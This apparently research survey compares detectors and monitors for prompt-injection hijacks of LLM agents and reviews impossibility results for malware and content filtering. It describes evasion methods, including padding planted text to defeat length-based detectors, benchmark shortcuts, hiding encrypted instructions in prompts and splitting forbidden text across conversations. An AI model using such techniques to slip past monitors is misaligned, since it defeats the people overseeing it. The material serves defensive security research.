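More recent detectors represent a computer's activity as a provenance graph, which records events such as one program starting another or writing to a file. Many learn a numerical description of each part of the graph from its surroundings, so nobody has to list the suspicious sequences. *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) examines whether malicious acts are really distinct from regular activity, and finds that common design choices left these detectors open to mimicry.

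Mimicry attacks surround malicious activity with harmless activity, so that its neighbourhood in the graph resembles a normal one. According to *SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (2026), a survey of this field, these attacks evaded every graph detector tested in one study, and their effect was unchanged. The survey also cites an analysis of public hand-written detection rules, many of which failed after small changes to commands. It concludes that neither learned nor rule-based detection was robust by construction in these tests.

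Papers on newer detectors report better results. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) found that adding 1,000 to 5,000 camouflage connections to a graph lowered its detector's scores only modestly. The detector assesses individual parts of the graph instead of whole regions, so harmless additions elsewhere have less effect. *ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector that learns which behaviour belongs to which kind of entity, so harmless actions that don't fit a program's identity make the program look more suspicious. The detector's performance remained stable under the attack by Goyal and colleagues.

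Designed rules can do well in this setting too. *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) presents a rule-based detector called CAPTAIN and compares it with FLASH, which uses a neural network. A mimicry attack had no effect on CAPTAIN, while FLASH withstood it to some extent.

*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* and *ProvAgent* were evaluated against an attack designed for earlier detectors, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who adapts to the new ones. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban (2026) point out that earlier attacks relied on how often events occur and largely overlooked detectors that also use the meaning and order of events. Those attacks are therefore less effective against such detectors, but this doesn't show that better attacks would fail.

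### The case for designed features

Mimicry therefore gives no general reason to prefer learned features, and designed ones have practical advantages, most clearly speed. A guardrail that checks every tool call adds its delay to every step, so a 4.6-millisecond check is more acceptable than a 43-millisecond one. Sanna reports less than one millisecond for the 51 features. Yu and colleagues suggest using their detector as a quick first check before a slower one, like the probe of Cunningham and colleagues. The first check would then need high recall more than high precision, because any attack it missed would never reach the second.

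Designed features also make alarms easier to investigate. An analyst can act on the information that an agent read a confidential contract and tried to mail it to a new recipient one turn later. But the features show only what the detector measured, not how much each one contributed to the alarm. The weights in a logistic regression show this as well, while the combined effect of 180 decision trees is harder to follow.

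Simple detectors also need little data. Sanna's used 160 training traces for each language model, and the AgentDrift baseline learns only six weights and a constant. This makes retraining easy, although somebody still has to collect new traces when the agent's model changes. Sanna recommends retraining every three months and immediately after a major update.

Finally, a designer can keep misleading information away from the detector. Most of the invented users and companies in AgentDrift's banking, web, coding and medical sessions appear in only one type of session, because of an error in how the researchers generated them. Pinjari and Saint-Germain showed that a program could use these identities alone to tell successful attacks from other sessions with 93% to 98% accuracy in those four fields. The six-feature baseline can't use the identities because it checks only whether an address is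 outside the user's circle. A learned detector that reads the full text could, so its developers would have to replace the names, or test it on users and companies missing from the training data, to find out whether it had learned anything about attacks.

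## Designed features, learned representations and a language-model monitor on the same agent traces

Researchers can find out what a detector has learned by testing it on sessions that differ from its training data in a known way. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on the same AgentDrift sessions, some with designed features and some with learned representations. They then changed the tools, the benchmark and the share of attacks, without readjusting any threshold on test data. They also tested a language-model monitor that they hadn't trained on any of these sessions.

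### The detectors

The simplest detector uses ten behavioural features:

- the number of tool calls, the number of different tools, and the ratio between them
- the number of times the agent called the same tool twice in a row
- the number and the share of calls whose tool name suggests an action, such as "send" or "delete"
- the largest and the average number of arguments in a call
- the largest and the average length of the text that the tools returned

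A logistic regression gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features. The combined detector works the same way but also counts how often the agent called each tool in the training data.

The sequence network represents each known tool by a list of learned numbers and gives all unknown tools one shared list. It processes the calls in order, updating an internal summary after each one, and then adds the ten behavioural features.

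The word detector resembles a spam filter. It weights the words and word pairs in the whole session, including the planted text, and gives less weight to words that occur in many sessions. The embedding detector, whose design comes from DriftNet, also uses the full text of each step, but a language model first turns that text into numbers.

AlignmentCheck, the behaviour monitor in LlamaFirewall, uses a language model to judge after each action whether the agent has started to work towards something the user never requested. The model receives the user's request and every action up to that point. The monitor flags a session if the model answers yes for any action. Abbasi and colleagues ran the published prompt with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They left out LlamaFirewall's text classifier and ran the monitor on finished sessions, so their setup does not reproduce LlamaFirewall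 as Meta deploys it.

### How DriftNet mixes the two kinds of feature

In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) present a detector built for their own AgentDrift collection. For each step, it joins the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the returned text into one string. A small language model, used as a sentence encoder without further training, turns the string into 768 numbers. DriftNet then adds four designed features. Three concern email addresses in the arguments, such as whether one belongs to someone outside the user's circle, and the fourth records whether there is an outside web address.

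In one banking session, the agent looks up loan fees, and the returned text contains a planted instruction to send customer data to an outside address. All four designed features are zero at this step because the agent's own arguments are still harmless. In the next step, the agent adds the address as a beneficiary, and the features for outside recipients change. The embedding can represent the planted text, while the designed features record whether the agent acted on it.

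A transformer with fewer than two million parameters compares all the steps with one another. It classifies the session and labels each step as ordinary, the entry point of an attack, hijacked, or an attack the agent resisted.

On tasks not in the training data, DriftNet caught 98.5% of attacks. The six-feature baseline from the AgentDrift study, retrained on the same sessions, caught 57.9%. The difference was largest for partial hijacks, where DriftNet caught 98.6% and the baseline 11.1%. DriftNet flagged 2.9% of the hard negatives and none of the 218 attacks the agent resisted.

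It missed only twelve attacks. In eleven of them, the harmful action stayed inside the user's own systems, for example freezing a card, so the four designed features did not indicate it. In nine, the text labelled as the entry point contained no readable instruction, which suggests some of the misses come from errors in the synthetic data.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain did not measure how well DriftNet works without the four features. Abbasi and colleagues wrote their own version because the original code was unavailable, and setting the four features to zero did not detectably change its results on the AgentDojo benchmark. This suggests that its performance there came mostly from the embeddings, but it is weak evidence about AgentDrift, where outside recipients are more informative.

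### When every tool is new

AgentDrift covers five domains that share no tools. Abbasi and colleagues tested each detector on each domain after training it on the other four, so every tool in the test was new to the detector. The table gives the AUROCs from this test and from the AgentDojo test described below.

| Detector | AgentDrift, known tools | AgentDrift, all tools new | AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
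|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten behavioural features | 0.830 | 0.792–0.896 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined with tool counts | 0.879 | 0.739–0.862 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 0.639–0.736 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.998 | 0.904–0.959 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word weights | 0.999 | 0.980–0.996 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 0.829–0.925 | 0.930, no training | no training |

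With known tools, the sequence network was better than the combined detector, which was better than the ten features alone. With new tools, this order reversed in every domain. The embedding detector remained better than all three.

This looks like a defeat for designed features, but the ten behavioural features by themselves did not get worse. Their AUROC showed no detectable change in any domain compared with a model that had trained on that domain. The damage came from the information about tools. The combined detector's score has the form

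score = behaviour part + tool part + constant.

If all the tools are unknown, every tool count is zero, so the tool part of the score is the same for every session and the ranking depends only on the behaviour weights. Training had fitted those weights together with the tool counts, and they ranked the new sessions worse than behaviour weights fitted without the tool counts.

The constant does affect the number of alarms. It added between 1.65 and 1.90 to the log-odds of an attack, which multiplies the odds by about five to seven. In the new domains, the combined detector flagged between 50% and 72% of harmless sessions.

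The sequence network had a similar problem. No training session contained an unknown tool, so training never adjusted the numbers that represent one. Abbasi and colleagues largely fixed this by replacing a random 20% of the tools with the unknown-tool symbol during training. The network's AUROC on new domains rose to between 0.747 and 0.870, and its performance on known tools did not drop.

Deployed detectors will more often have to handle a mix of old and new tools. The researchers simulated this by hiding some tool names in the ordinary test. When the detectors could recognise about half of the calls, the combined detector no longer outperformed the ten behavioural features alone, and the sequence network also lost its advantage. A company that replaces half of its agents' tools could be better off with the simpler detector.

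The embedding detector can place a new tool's name near similar names it already represents, which probably helps explain why its ranking held up. But its threshold did not transfer. The detector had flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions with known tools, but it flagged 10.6% in the web domain. At that rate, if 2% of sessions were attacks, precision could be at most 16%. In banking, the detector caught only 34.5% of attacks at the same threshold.

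An operator can reset a threshold without labelled attacks by choosing the value that gives the usual number of alarms on local sessions. With 200 such sessions, this reduced the combined detector's false-positive rate to between 22% and 31% on average. Resetting the threshold couldn't improve the poor ranking, and the sequence network's recall fell to between 12% and 27% in a version of the test with 2% attacks.

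### Tests that share tasks with the training data

A test can also be too easy because the same tasks appear in training and testing. Zavrak (2026) measured this effect in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, using a detector that Abbasi and colleagues call MCPShield. MCPShield monitors calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

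The main data came from a benchmark with 80 tasks, 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In the attacked sessions, an attacker changed the arguments of a tool call, the tool's response, or both. Zavrak described each call in two ways. The first used only the tool's name, a number computed from the arguments, and the length of the response. The second used sentence embeddings of the arguments and the response.

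| Description of each call | AUROC, random split | AUROC, no shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name, argument number, response length | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Different tasks need different tools, so if sessions from one task are on both sides of the split, a detector can learn which tools belong to which task and use this to help guess the label. Separating the tasks lowered the AUROC of the simple description by 25.8 points and that of the embeddings by 10.1 points, so the embeddings also benefited from the overlap, but less.

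Separating the tasks made hardly any difference on AgentDrift. A detector that used only tool counts scored 0.777 on the ordinary split and 0.788 on unseen tasks. All tasks within an AgentDrift domain use the same tools, so separating them is a milder test there than on a collection where new tasks bring new tools.

Zavrak's best detector on unseen tasks, with an AUROC of 0.975, applied decision trees to the averages and maxima of the embeddings. Graph neural networks, which also model the connections between calls, did worse. However, all the attacked sessions came from one language model, while the harmless ones came from eight. Zavrak showed that the simple description couldn't be used to identify the model, but concedes that the embeddings might partly reflect its writing style. On another benchmark, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, no detector exceeded 0.784.

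### A second benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues next applied the detectors they had trained on AgentDrift to recorded AgentDojo runs by five commercial language models. The runs included 392 harmless sessions and 2,294 in which the attacker had achieved their goal. None of the trained detectors did detectably better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.473 and 0.520. The combined detector flagged 22.4% of the harmless sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones.

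When the researchers trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on different user tasks, every AUROC was much higher, so the earlier low scores were not due to AgentDojo being too hard. The word detector reached 0.996. The ten behavioural features reached only 0.741, so they were weak on AgentDojo even with suitable training.

New tools are part of the explanation, since only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift. But the word and embedding detectors had worked well on new tools within AgentDrift, yet they also failed on AgentDojo. Because the attacks, the source of the sessions and the definition of a successful attack also differ between the benchmarks, the experiment can't show which difference matters most.

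AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. It receives the agent's actions but not the text that the tools returned, and its prompt is about how those actions relate to the user's request. That relation has much the same meaning in both benchmarks, unlike a typical word or session length. Abbasi and colleagues consider this explanation consistent with the results but not proven. Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the monitor may have had an advantage there.

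### What the trained detectors had learned

The word detector's weights show how it could be almost perfect on AgentDrift and useless on AgentDojo. The token "2026" was its strongest sign that an AgentDrift session was harmless. That token appeared in 74.2% of ordinary training sessions and 84.8% of failed attacks, but in only 4.6% of successful attacks and none of the hard negatives.

The language model that generated AgentDrift used a different template for each type of session, and the templates left clues in the text, such as the year, that have nothing to do with hijacking. Removing the digits, replacing the names or masking details of the invented companies changed the AUROC by at most 0.001, so the clues must be spread over many words, and removing a few obvious ones would not solve the problem.

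DriftNet's sentence encoder processes the same text. Pinjari and Saint-Germain calculate that, on the split they used, a program could classify 86.9% of sessions correctly just by looking up each session's invented user and company. Always choosing the more common class would give 55.0%. They argue that such a lookup can't explain how precisely DriftNet locates the hijacked steps within a session. That is a good argument against names as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the templates also mark individual steps.

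AgentDojo has a different shortcut. Five fixed strings from its attack texts occurred in 99.6% of successful attacks and in no harmless session. A rule that only looks for these strings has an AUROC of 0.998. The same strings occurred in 94.7% of unsuccessful attacks, so the rule detects known attack text whether or not the agent obeyed it. Like any phrase list, the rule is vulnerable to rewording. A trained detector with an AUROC of 0.996 may have learned little more than these strings.

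The unsuccessful attacks help separate an attack's form from its effect. The word detector trained on AgentDojo flagged 30.8% of them, while the AlignmentCheck monitor flagged 21.2% with Llama and 6.3% with Claude. The monitor depends more on what the agent did, which an operator needs to know before undoing the agent's work.

### The monitor's alarms when attacks are rare

AlignmentCheck's good ranking does not make its alarms reliable. The formula for precision introduced with the guardrails gives the following results if 2% of sessions are attacks and the monitor uses its published decision rule:

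| Benchmark | Model | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |
| AgentDrift | Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
| AgentDrift | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

On AgentDojo, an analyst would get about nine false alarms for each real attack with Llama and about two with Claude. Claude's figure is uncertain because it depends on roughly 15 false alarms among 392 harmless sessions. The 95% interval for the share of its alarms that are real runs from 0.203 to 0.591. Claude did worse than Llama on AgentDrift, which a Llama 3.3 model generated. Text in a Llama style may have been easier for Llama to classify.

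The decision rule contributes to the false alarms because one mistaken answer is enough to flag a session. If the model wrongly flagged 3% of harmless actions, independently of one another, it would flag

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%

of harmless sessions with six actions. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce this, at the risk of missing hijacks that need only one harmful action.

Some trained detectors had much better precision on AgentDrift. The sequence network reached a precision of 0.238 at the same attack rate, and the word detector raised no false alarms in 825 harmless sessions, probably because of the templates. But neither detector ranked AgentDojo sessions better than chance. An operator would have to choose between a monitor that transfers but raises many false alarms and a trained detector whose accuracy may disappear on real sessions.

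### Making the planted text longer

The experiment closest to a change of form concerned the length of the text that tools return. Average length had the largest weight among the ten behavioural features, and shorter texts counted as evidence of an attack. In AgentDrift, even the harmless steps of attacked sessions return unusually short texts, which again suggests that the difference comes from how the sessions were generated.

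Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text in each attacked test session and scored the sessions again at the same thresholds:

| Detector | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten features combined with tool counts | 0.771 | 0.033 |
| Sequence network | 0.682 | 0.000 |
| Step embeddings | 0.796 | 0.531 |

Suppose a session contains six returned texts of 100 characters each. Adding 1,200 characters to one of them raises the average length from 100 to 300 and the maximum from 100 to 1,300. The tool calls don't change, but two of the ten features now resemble those of a harmless session. The sequence network uses these features too, so learning the order of the calls did not protect it.

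The embedding detector, which has no length feature, kept two thirds of its recall. It still lost more than a quarter of the attacks it should have flagged, probably because the extra text changed the embedding of the step that contained it. Padding alone can't affect AlignmentCheck, which doesn't receive the returned text.

The ten behavioural features were stable on new tools largely because of the two length features, which measure something the attacker writes. Without those two, AUROC fell by between 0.112 and 0.221 in the new domains. The two alone came within 0.053 of the AUROC of all ten.

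In this test, Abbasi and colleagues changed only the recorded sessions and recalculated the scores. They did not run an agent on the longer texts, so they don't know whether the attacks would still have worked. They plausibly would have, because the instruction was intact, but an agent might give less weight to it in a longer text.

Length also related to attacks differently in AgentDojo, where hijacked sessions had slightly longer returned texts than harmless ones. Padding the attacks there slightly raised the recall of the combined detector trained on AgentDojo. An attacker who knew only that a detector measured length would have to find out which lengths it treated as suspicious.

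### Using the agent's own hidden states

Anthropic's final classifier system uses a linear probe on the guarded model's internal activations. An operator who runs an agent's model can use the same kind of probe to detect an injection before the agent acts.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on eight models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes used the hidden states from the point where the agent is about to begin its next reply to recognise whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On AgentDojo sessions where the kind of attack, the agent's instructions and the set of tasks were all new, the AUROCs were between 0.934 and 0.979. These figures may be slightly too high, because they come from the layer of each model that did best on this test.

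The probe for one small model, Qwen3-8B, also reached 0.965 on sessions from two other benchmarks and 0.940 on a Chinese translation of AgentDojo. These results are evidence that it had not merely learned AgentDojo's fixed strings. The probe also worked on other models' sessions, so an operator could use a small open model to check the sessions of an agent whose hidden states are inaccessible.

The good transfer is hard to compare with the failure of the detectors trained on AgentDrift, because Dong and colleagues detect whether the agent was exposed to an injection, not whether it obeyed. Exposure is probably easier to recognise, but an operator who blocked every exposed session would also stop agents that had correctly ignored the attack.

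A milder response is to insert a short warning into the agent's reasoning when the probe's score exceeds 0.5 and let the agent continue. A false alarm then disrupts the agent less than halting it would. On eight difficult combinations of attack and task, the warning reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to 0%, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 92.4% to 89.7%. For GPT-oss-20B, attack success fell from 44.0% to 7.0%.

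Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, trained probes to distinguish hijacked sessions from normal ones in nine models, with AUROCs from 0.878 to 1.000. In most models they compared, the hidden states were more informative just after the agent received the tool's output than when it was calling the next tool. For Qwen3-14B, a probe that flagged 5% of normal sessions caught 97% of hijacked ones at the earlier point and 53% at the later one. A keyword filter did not protect this model, and attacks succeeded slightly more often with the filter than without it.

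However, Zhu and colleagues used only AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 16 user tasks and nine attack goals, and held back a fifth of the sessions for testing. The probes may have benefited from similar sessions in training, as Zavrak's detector did. Dong and colleagues also point out that comparing hijacked with normal sessions does not separate encountering an injection from obeying it. A probe could score well by recognising that an injection was present.

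Zhu and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at the probe. Dong and colleagues tested two on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B. In one, a language model repeatedly rewrote the planted text and kept the versions that hijacked the agent. The probes had AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992 on these, respectively. In the other, the planted text also included a request that the model not represent the injection internally, and the AUROCs were 1.000 and 0.956.

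This is encouraging, particularly because the rewritten attacks hijacked the agent. But the search selected attacks for success against the agent, not for a low probe score, and asking a model to change its hidden states is a crude way to attack a probe. In other settings, attackers with access to a model's internals have evaded detectors based on hidden states.

### Attackers who adapt

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that only one, of Praetor, tested adaptive attackers, who revise their attacks in response to the detector. Praetor compares an agent's steps with a map of permitted behaviour and checks the arguments with embeddings. The other ten evaluations, including those of DriftNet and MCPShield, used fixed attacks. Abbasi and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker either.

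A recall of 98.5% on fixed attacks therefore means that the detector recognises nearly all attacks of a known kind, but it doesn't show how many an opponent could get through by revising them a few times. Even one crude change can sharply reduce recall, as in the padding test, where the combined detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%.

The detectors' ranking could also change under a different attack. Embeddings withstood padding better than the designed features did, but two of the designed features measured length directly, which made them especially vulnerable to padding. An attacker who adjusted the wording to change the embeddings might get the opposite result. Robustness can be specific to one attack method, as in earlier tests where PDF malware detectors that withstood one automated search caught none of the attacks from another.

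An attacker trying to evade AlignmentCheck would have to change what the agent does or choose a goal that resembles the user's request. Either could make the attack less useful or less likely to succeed, and that loss would be the monitor's contribution to security. Researchers would need live agents to measure this loss, because an attacker's revised text can lead to actions that no recorded session contains. They would also have to count how many attempts the attacker needs. Lowd and Meek counted attempts for spam filters, but the ten evaluations without adaptive attackers give no comparable figure for agents.

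## What has been proved about recognising malice in every form

Even an experiment with live agents would cover only the attacks that somebody tried. Whether a detector could recognise an attack in every possible form is a mathematical question, and researchers first answered it for computer viruses in the 1980s.

### Why no program can identify every virus

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, imagined a perfect detector D that can correctly determine, for any program, whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs. He then described a program that runs D on itself, infects nothing if D classifies it as a virus, and infects another program if D classifies it as harmless. D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector can't exist.

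Cohen's program is an odd threat, because it is harmless whenever D flags it. A proof in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) shows the source of the difficulty more clearly. Evans starts with any program P, redirects everything it writes to temporary copies of files so that it can't infect anything, and then adds an infection as the last step. The combined program is a virus if and only if P eventually finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore reveal whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that.

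The same proof works if the last step deletes files or sends out a password. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers such cases in general. As Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) state it in *LLM Censorship*, no algorithm can decide for every program M whether

L(M) ∈ 𝒫,

where L(M) describes the program's behaviour as the set of inputs it accepts, and 𝒫 is the set of permitted behaviours. The only exceptions are trivial rules that permit every program or none. Rice's theorem covers infection only if changes to other files count as part of a program's output, whereas Cohen's proof deals with infection directly.

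Cohen also proved that no procedure can always decide whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. He imagined two versions that both run such a procedure on themselves. They print different numbers if it classifies them as equivalent and behave identically if it classifies them as different, so either answer is wrong. Canonicalisation can therefore never be complete for programs. If it gave the same standard form to all equivalent programs and to no others, comparing two standard forms would decide whether the programs were equivalent.

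D can be any computation, so these proofs apply equally to a list of patterns and a neural network.

### What a detector can still do

Cohen points out that for any particular virus, some detector can catch it. But no single detector can be right about all programs. Every detector must miss some viruses, flag some harmless programs or sometimes fail to answer, but its designer can choose among these failures.

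One option is to accept both false alarms and missed attacks. Cohen suggests flagging events that are rare in normal use once they pass a threshold, but notes that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. The behavioural detectors for agents have the same problem.

A guardrail can also refuse anything it can't analyse. Evans notes that a program always finishes if it never jumps back to an earlier instruction. A scanner that accepted only scripts without loops could, in principle, follow every path through them to the end, but it would reject a lot of useful software. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) found that a system could be protected from viruses only if it restricted sharing or the treatment of information as a program. A mail system that can only display text is one example of such a system. An agent is close to the opposite, since it may follow instructions in any text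 it reads.

The proofs also assume unlimited memory. Evans explains that a real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a detector could in theory simulate a program until it stops or repeats a state. But there are far too many states for this to be practical.

Finally, a guardrail can monitor the program as it runs. In Evans's construction, it can let P run and stop the infection when the program attempts it, so it doesn't have to predict whether P will finish. However, it still has to distinguish legitimate actions from illegitimate ones. Cohen gives the example of a compiler, which translates source code into other programs. When a compiler compiles a new version of itself, it meets his definition of a virus, although this is a normal use.

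### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by observing a program's steps and stopping the program before a forbidden one. The monitor can use only the steps taken so far in the current run, not future steps, other possible runs or the program's code.

An enforceable rule must therefore meet three conditions. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, because the monitor has no other run to compare it with. Any violation must occur after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never intervene. Later steps must not be able to repair a violation, because the program might stop before they happen. Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a safety property. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can't exactly enforce any other rule.

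The following table applies his categories to an agent:

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it exactly? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the payroll folder | yes | The monitor can stop the forbidden call. |
| Never send a message after reading a confidential file | yes | The monitor only has to remember whether the agent has read such a file. |
| Never let a message depend on confidential data | no | The answer depends on what the agent would have sent if the data had been different. |
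| Eventually answer the user | no | At any point, the agent might still answer later. |
| Answer within 60 seconds | no | This is a safety property, but the monitor can't stop the clock. |

Suppose an agent reads a salary file and then emails the word "yes" to an outsider. The word reveals something about the salary only if the agent would have written something else for a different salary, and a monitor can't observe that other run. The monitor can instead forbid all messages after a confidential read, which would stop this leak but also block harmless messages. SkillDetonate makes a similar compromise by marking every file that a program writes after reading a secret.

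The rule against sending works only if the definition of "send" covers every way to send. Schneider warns that there may be many, some obvious and others deep in the system.

A learned monitor that receives the same steps has the same limits, because those limits come from missing information. Schneider leaves open how much more a mechanism could enforce if it also analysed the program's code.

### Text that users can transform or divide

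A filter on a chatbot's answers has to classify text instead of actions. Glukhov and colleagues asked whether such a filter can classify text by its meaning. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, and that a transformed text counts as forbidden if the user can recover a forbidden text from it. The filter receives only the answer, without information about which transformations the user can reverse.

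Under these assumptions, the filter must allow every answer or none. If it forbids a text b, it must also forbid every other text a, because some reversible transformation turns b into a. The model may therefore have produced a from b, and the user may be able to recover b.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that a text must be forbidden if it could hide a forbidden meaning. "The weather is fine" could stand for pages of forbidden instructions, but only for a user with a codebook that already contains them. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would usually need a transformation that works without knowing the text in advance, such as encryption. An operator can reasonably reject the assumption and allow ordinary sentences despite the remote possibility of a code.

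The theorem also covers only filters that read just the model's answer. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't strictly apply to filters that also read the user's input, such as Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier, and they did not consider filters that use the model's internal representations, such as linear probes.

Their second argument is that a user can request harmless parts of a forbidden text in separate conversations and combine them, which a filter that judges one text at a time can't detect. Even if the filter permits only two answers, the user can let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and obtain the text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations, which an operator could notice. Dividing the text into a few large parts is more practical, but then the user has to know how they fit together.

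Neither argument depends on how the filter represents text. The theorem doesn't apply to a phrase list because the list checks only for certain strings, which is also why a transformed text can pass it. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security and limiting what untrusted inputs can cause. Schneider's monitors can enforce limits on access.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

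*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect and have no access to its internals. It proves that for some models, no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that there are many possible harmless prompts. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a set amount of computation, and using many processors at once doesn't make solving it faster.

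A language model writes text by choosing randomly among possible next words. In the proof, the attacker replaces the random numbers behind these choices with an encrypted instruction whose key is the solution to a puzzle. Well-encrypted data look random, so the resulting prompt looks ordinary. The model recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. If solving the puzzle takes ten seconds and the filter has only one, the filter can't detect the instruction.

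The proof shows that no fast filter works for every possible model, but it doesn't show that filters fail for any model in use. It relies on a model built to look for hidden instructions. Ball and colleagues concede that this model may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical.

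A filter could try to destroy hidden messages by rewriting each prompt, much as canonicalisation does. Ball and colleagues prove that this fails if a hidden mark in the text can survive the same kinds of edits. They also prove that filters on the model's output can fail, even with more computing time than the model. In that proof, whether an output is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle, so the result matters only where harm is hard to recognise. Harm is much easier to recognise when an agent tries to mail a confidential file to a stranger.

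Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. The theorem doesn't prove this for a particular model, but the conclusion is a reason to use the model's internals, as linear probes do. The theorem applies to filters with limited computing time and access, however their features were chosen. Designed features usually take little computation, so the theorem will normally cover a prompt filter that relies on them alone.

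### Ignoring form without ignoring meaning

Developers can also train a detector to ignore changes of form. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can go too far in classifiers trained to give the same answer for every input within some distance ε of an example.

For a guardrail, the distance could be the number of changed words. Replacing "auditor" with "competitor" in "Send the report to our auditor" changes one word and may turn a legitimate request into theft. A paraphrase might change six words and keep the meaning. A detector that ignores changes of up to six words would also ignore the new recipient, while one that ignores no changes might misjudge the paraphrase. No value of ε solves both problems, because the number of changed words doesn't measure how much the meaning changed.

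A suitable measure of distance between texts would place every text that shares an example's correct label closer to that example than any text with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification problem. Anyone who had it could classify every text correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving each new text the label of the nearest example.

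They tested the trade-off on images of handwritten digits. One classifier had a proof that it would stay correct on at least 87% of test images if no pixel changed by more than a set amount. The proof counted an answer as correct if it matched the image's original label. Within the same limit, one of the researchers edited 50 images by hand to turn them into different digits. The classifier agreed with human judges on only 12% of these. On 100 images altered by a program, it kept the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%.

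In another test, the program changed about 25 pixels per image. When people read the changed image as a different digit, an ordinary network matched their reading 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for five networks trained or designed to be robust. Training on rotated and shifted images helped, but networks trained to ignore large changes still did worse than an ordinary one.

These measurements cover only digits, so they don't show how large the effect would be for text. But the argument applies to any measure of distance, and hand-designed features have a similar problem. A detector that uses them ignores every difference they don't measure, such as authorisation in the invented office example. A learned representation can also ignore the wrong differences, and there is no list of the ones it ignores. Conserved features can help in training because they identify some of the differences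 that a detector must not ignore.

### Worst cases and actual attacks

These theorems concern the worst case. Cohen's proof needs only one program that defeats a detector, and the proof by Ball and colleagues needs only one model, so neither shows how often such cases occur. Most of the malicious ClawHub skills that Guo and colleagues collected used a fake prerequisite, and no theorem rules out a scanner that recognises that pattern.

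Attackers can look for a detector's weak points, so even a rare one may matter. But the attacks in the earlier experiments were simpler than the constructions in these proofs. Adding a single page got many malicious PDFs past PDFrate, and longer returned texts made one agent detector miss almost every attack. Better features could have prevented both failures, so undecidability doesn't excuse them.

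The theorems also don't show how much effort an attack takes, but they do show that a vendor is wrong to claim its scanner can identify every malicious program from its code, always give an answer and never raise a false alarm. This holds whether the scanner uses designed features or learned ones.
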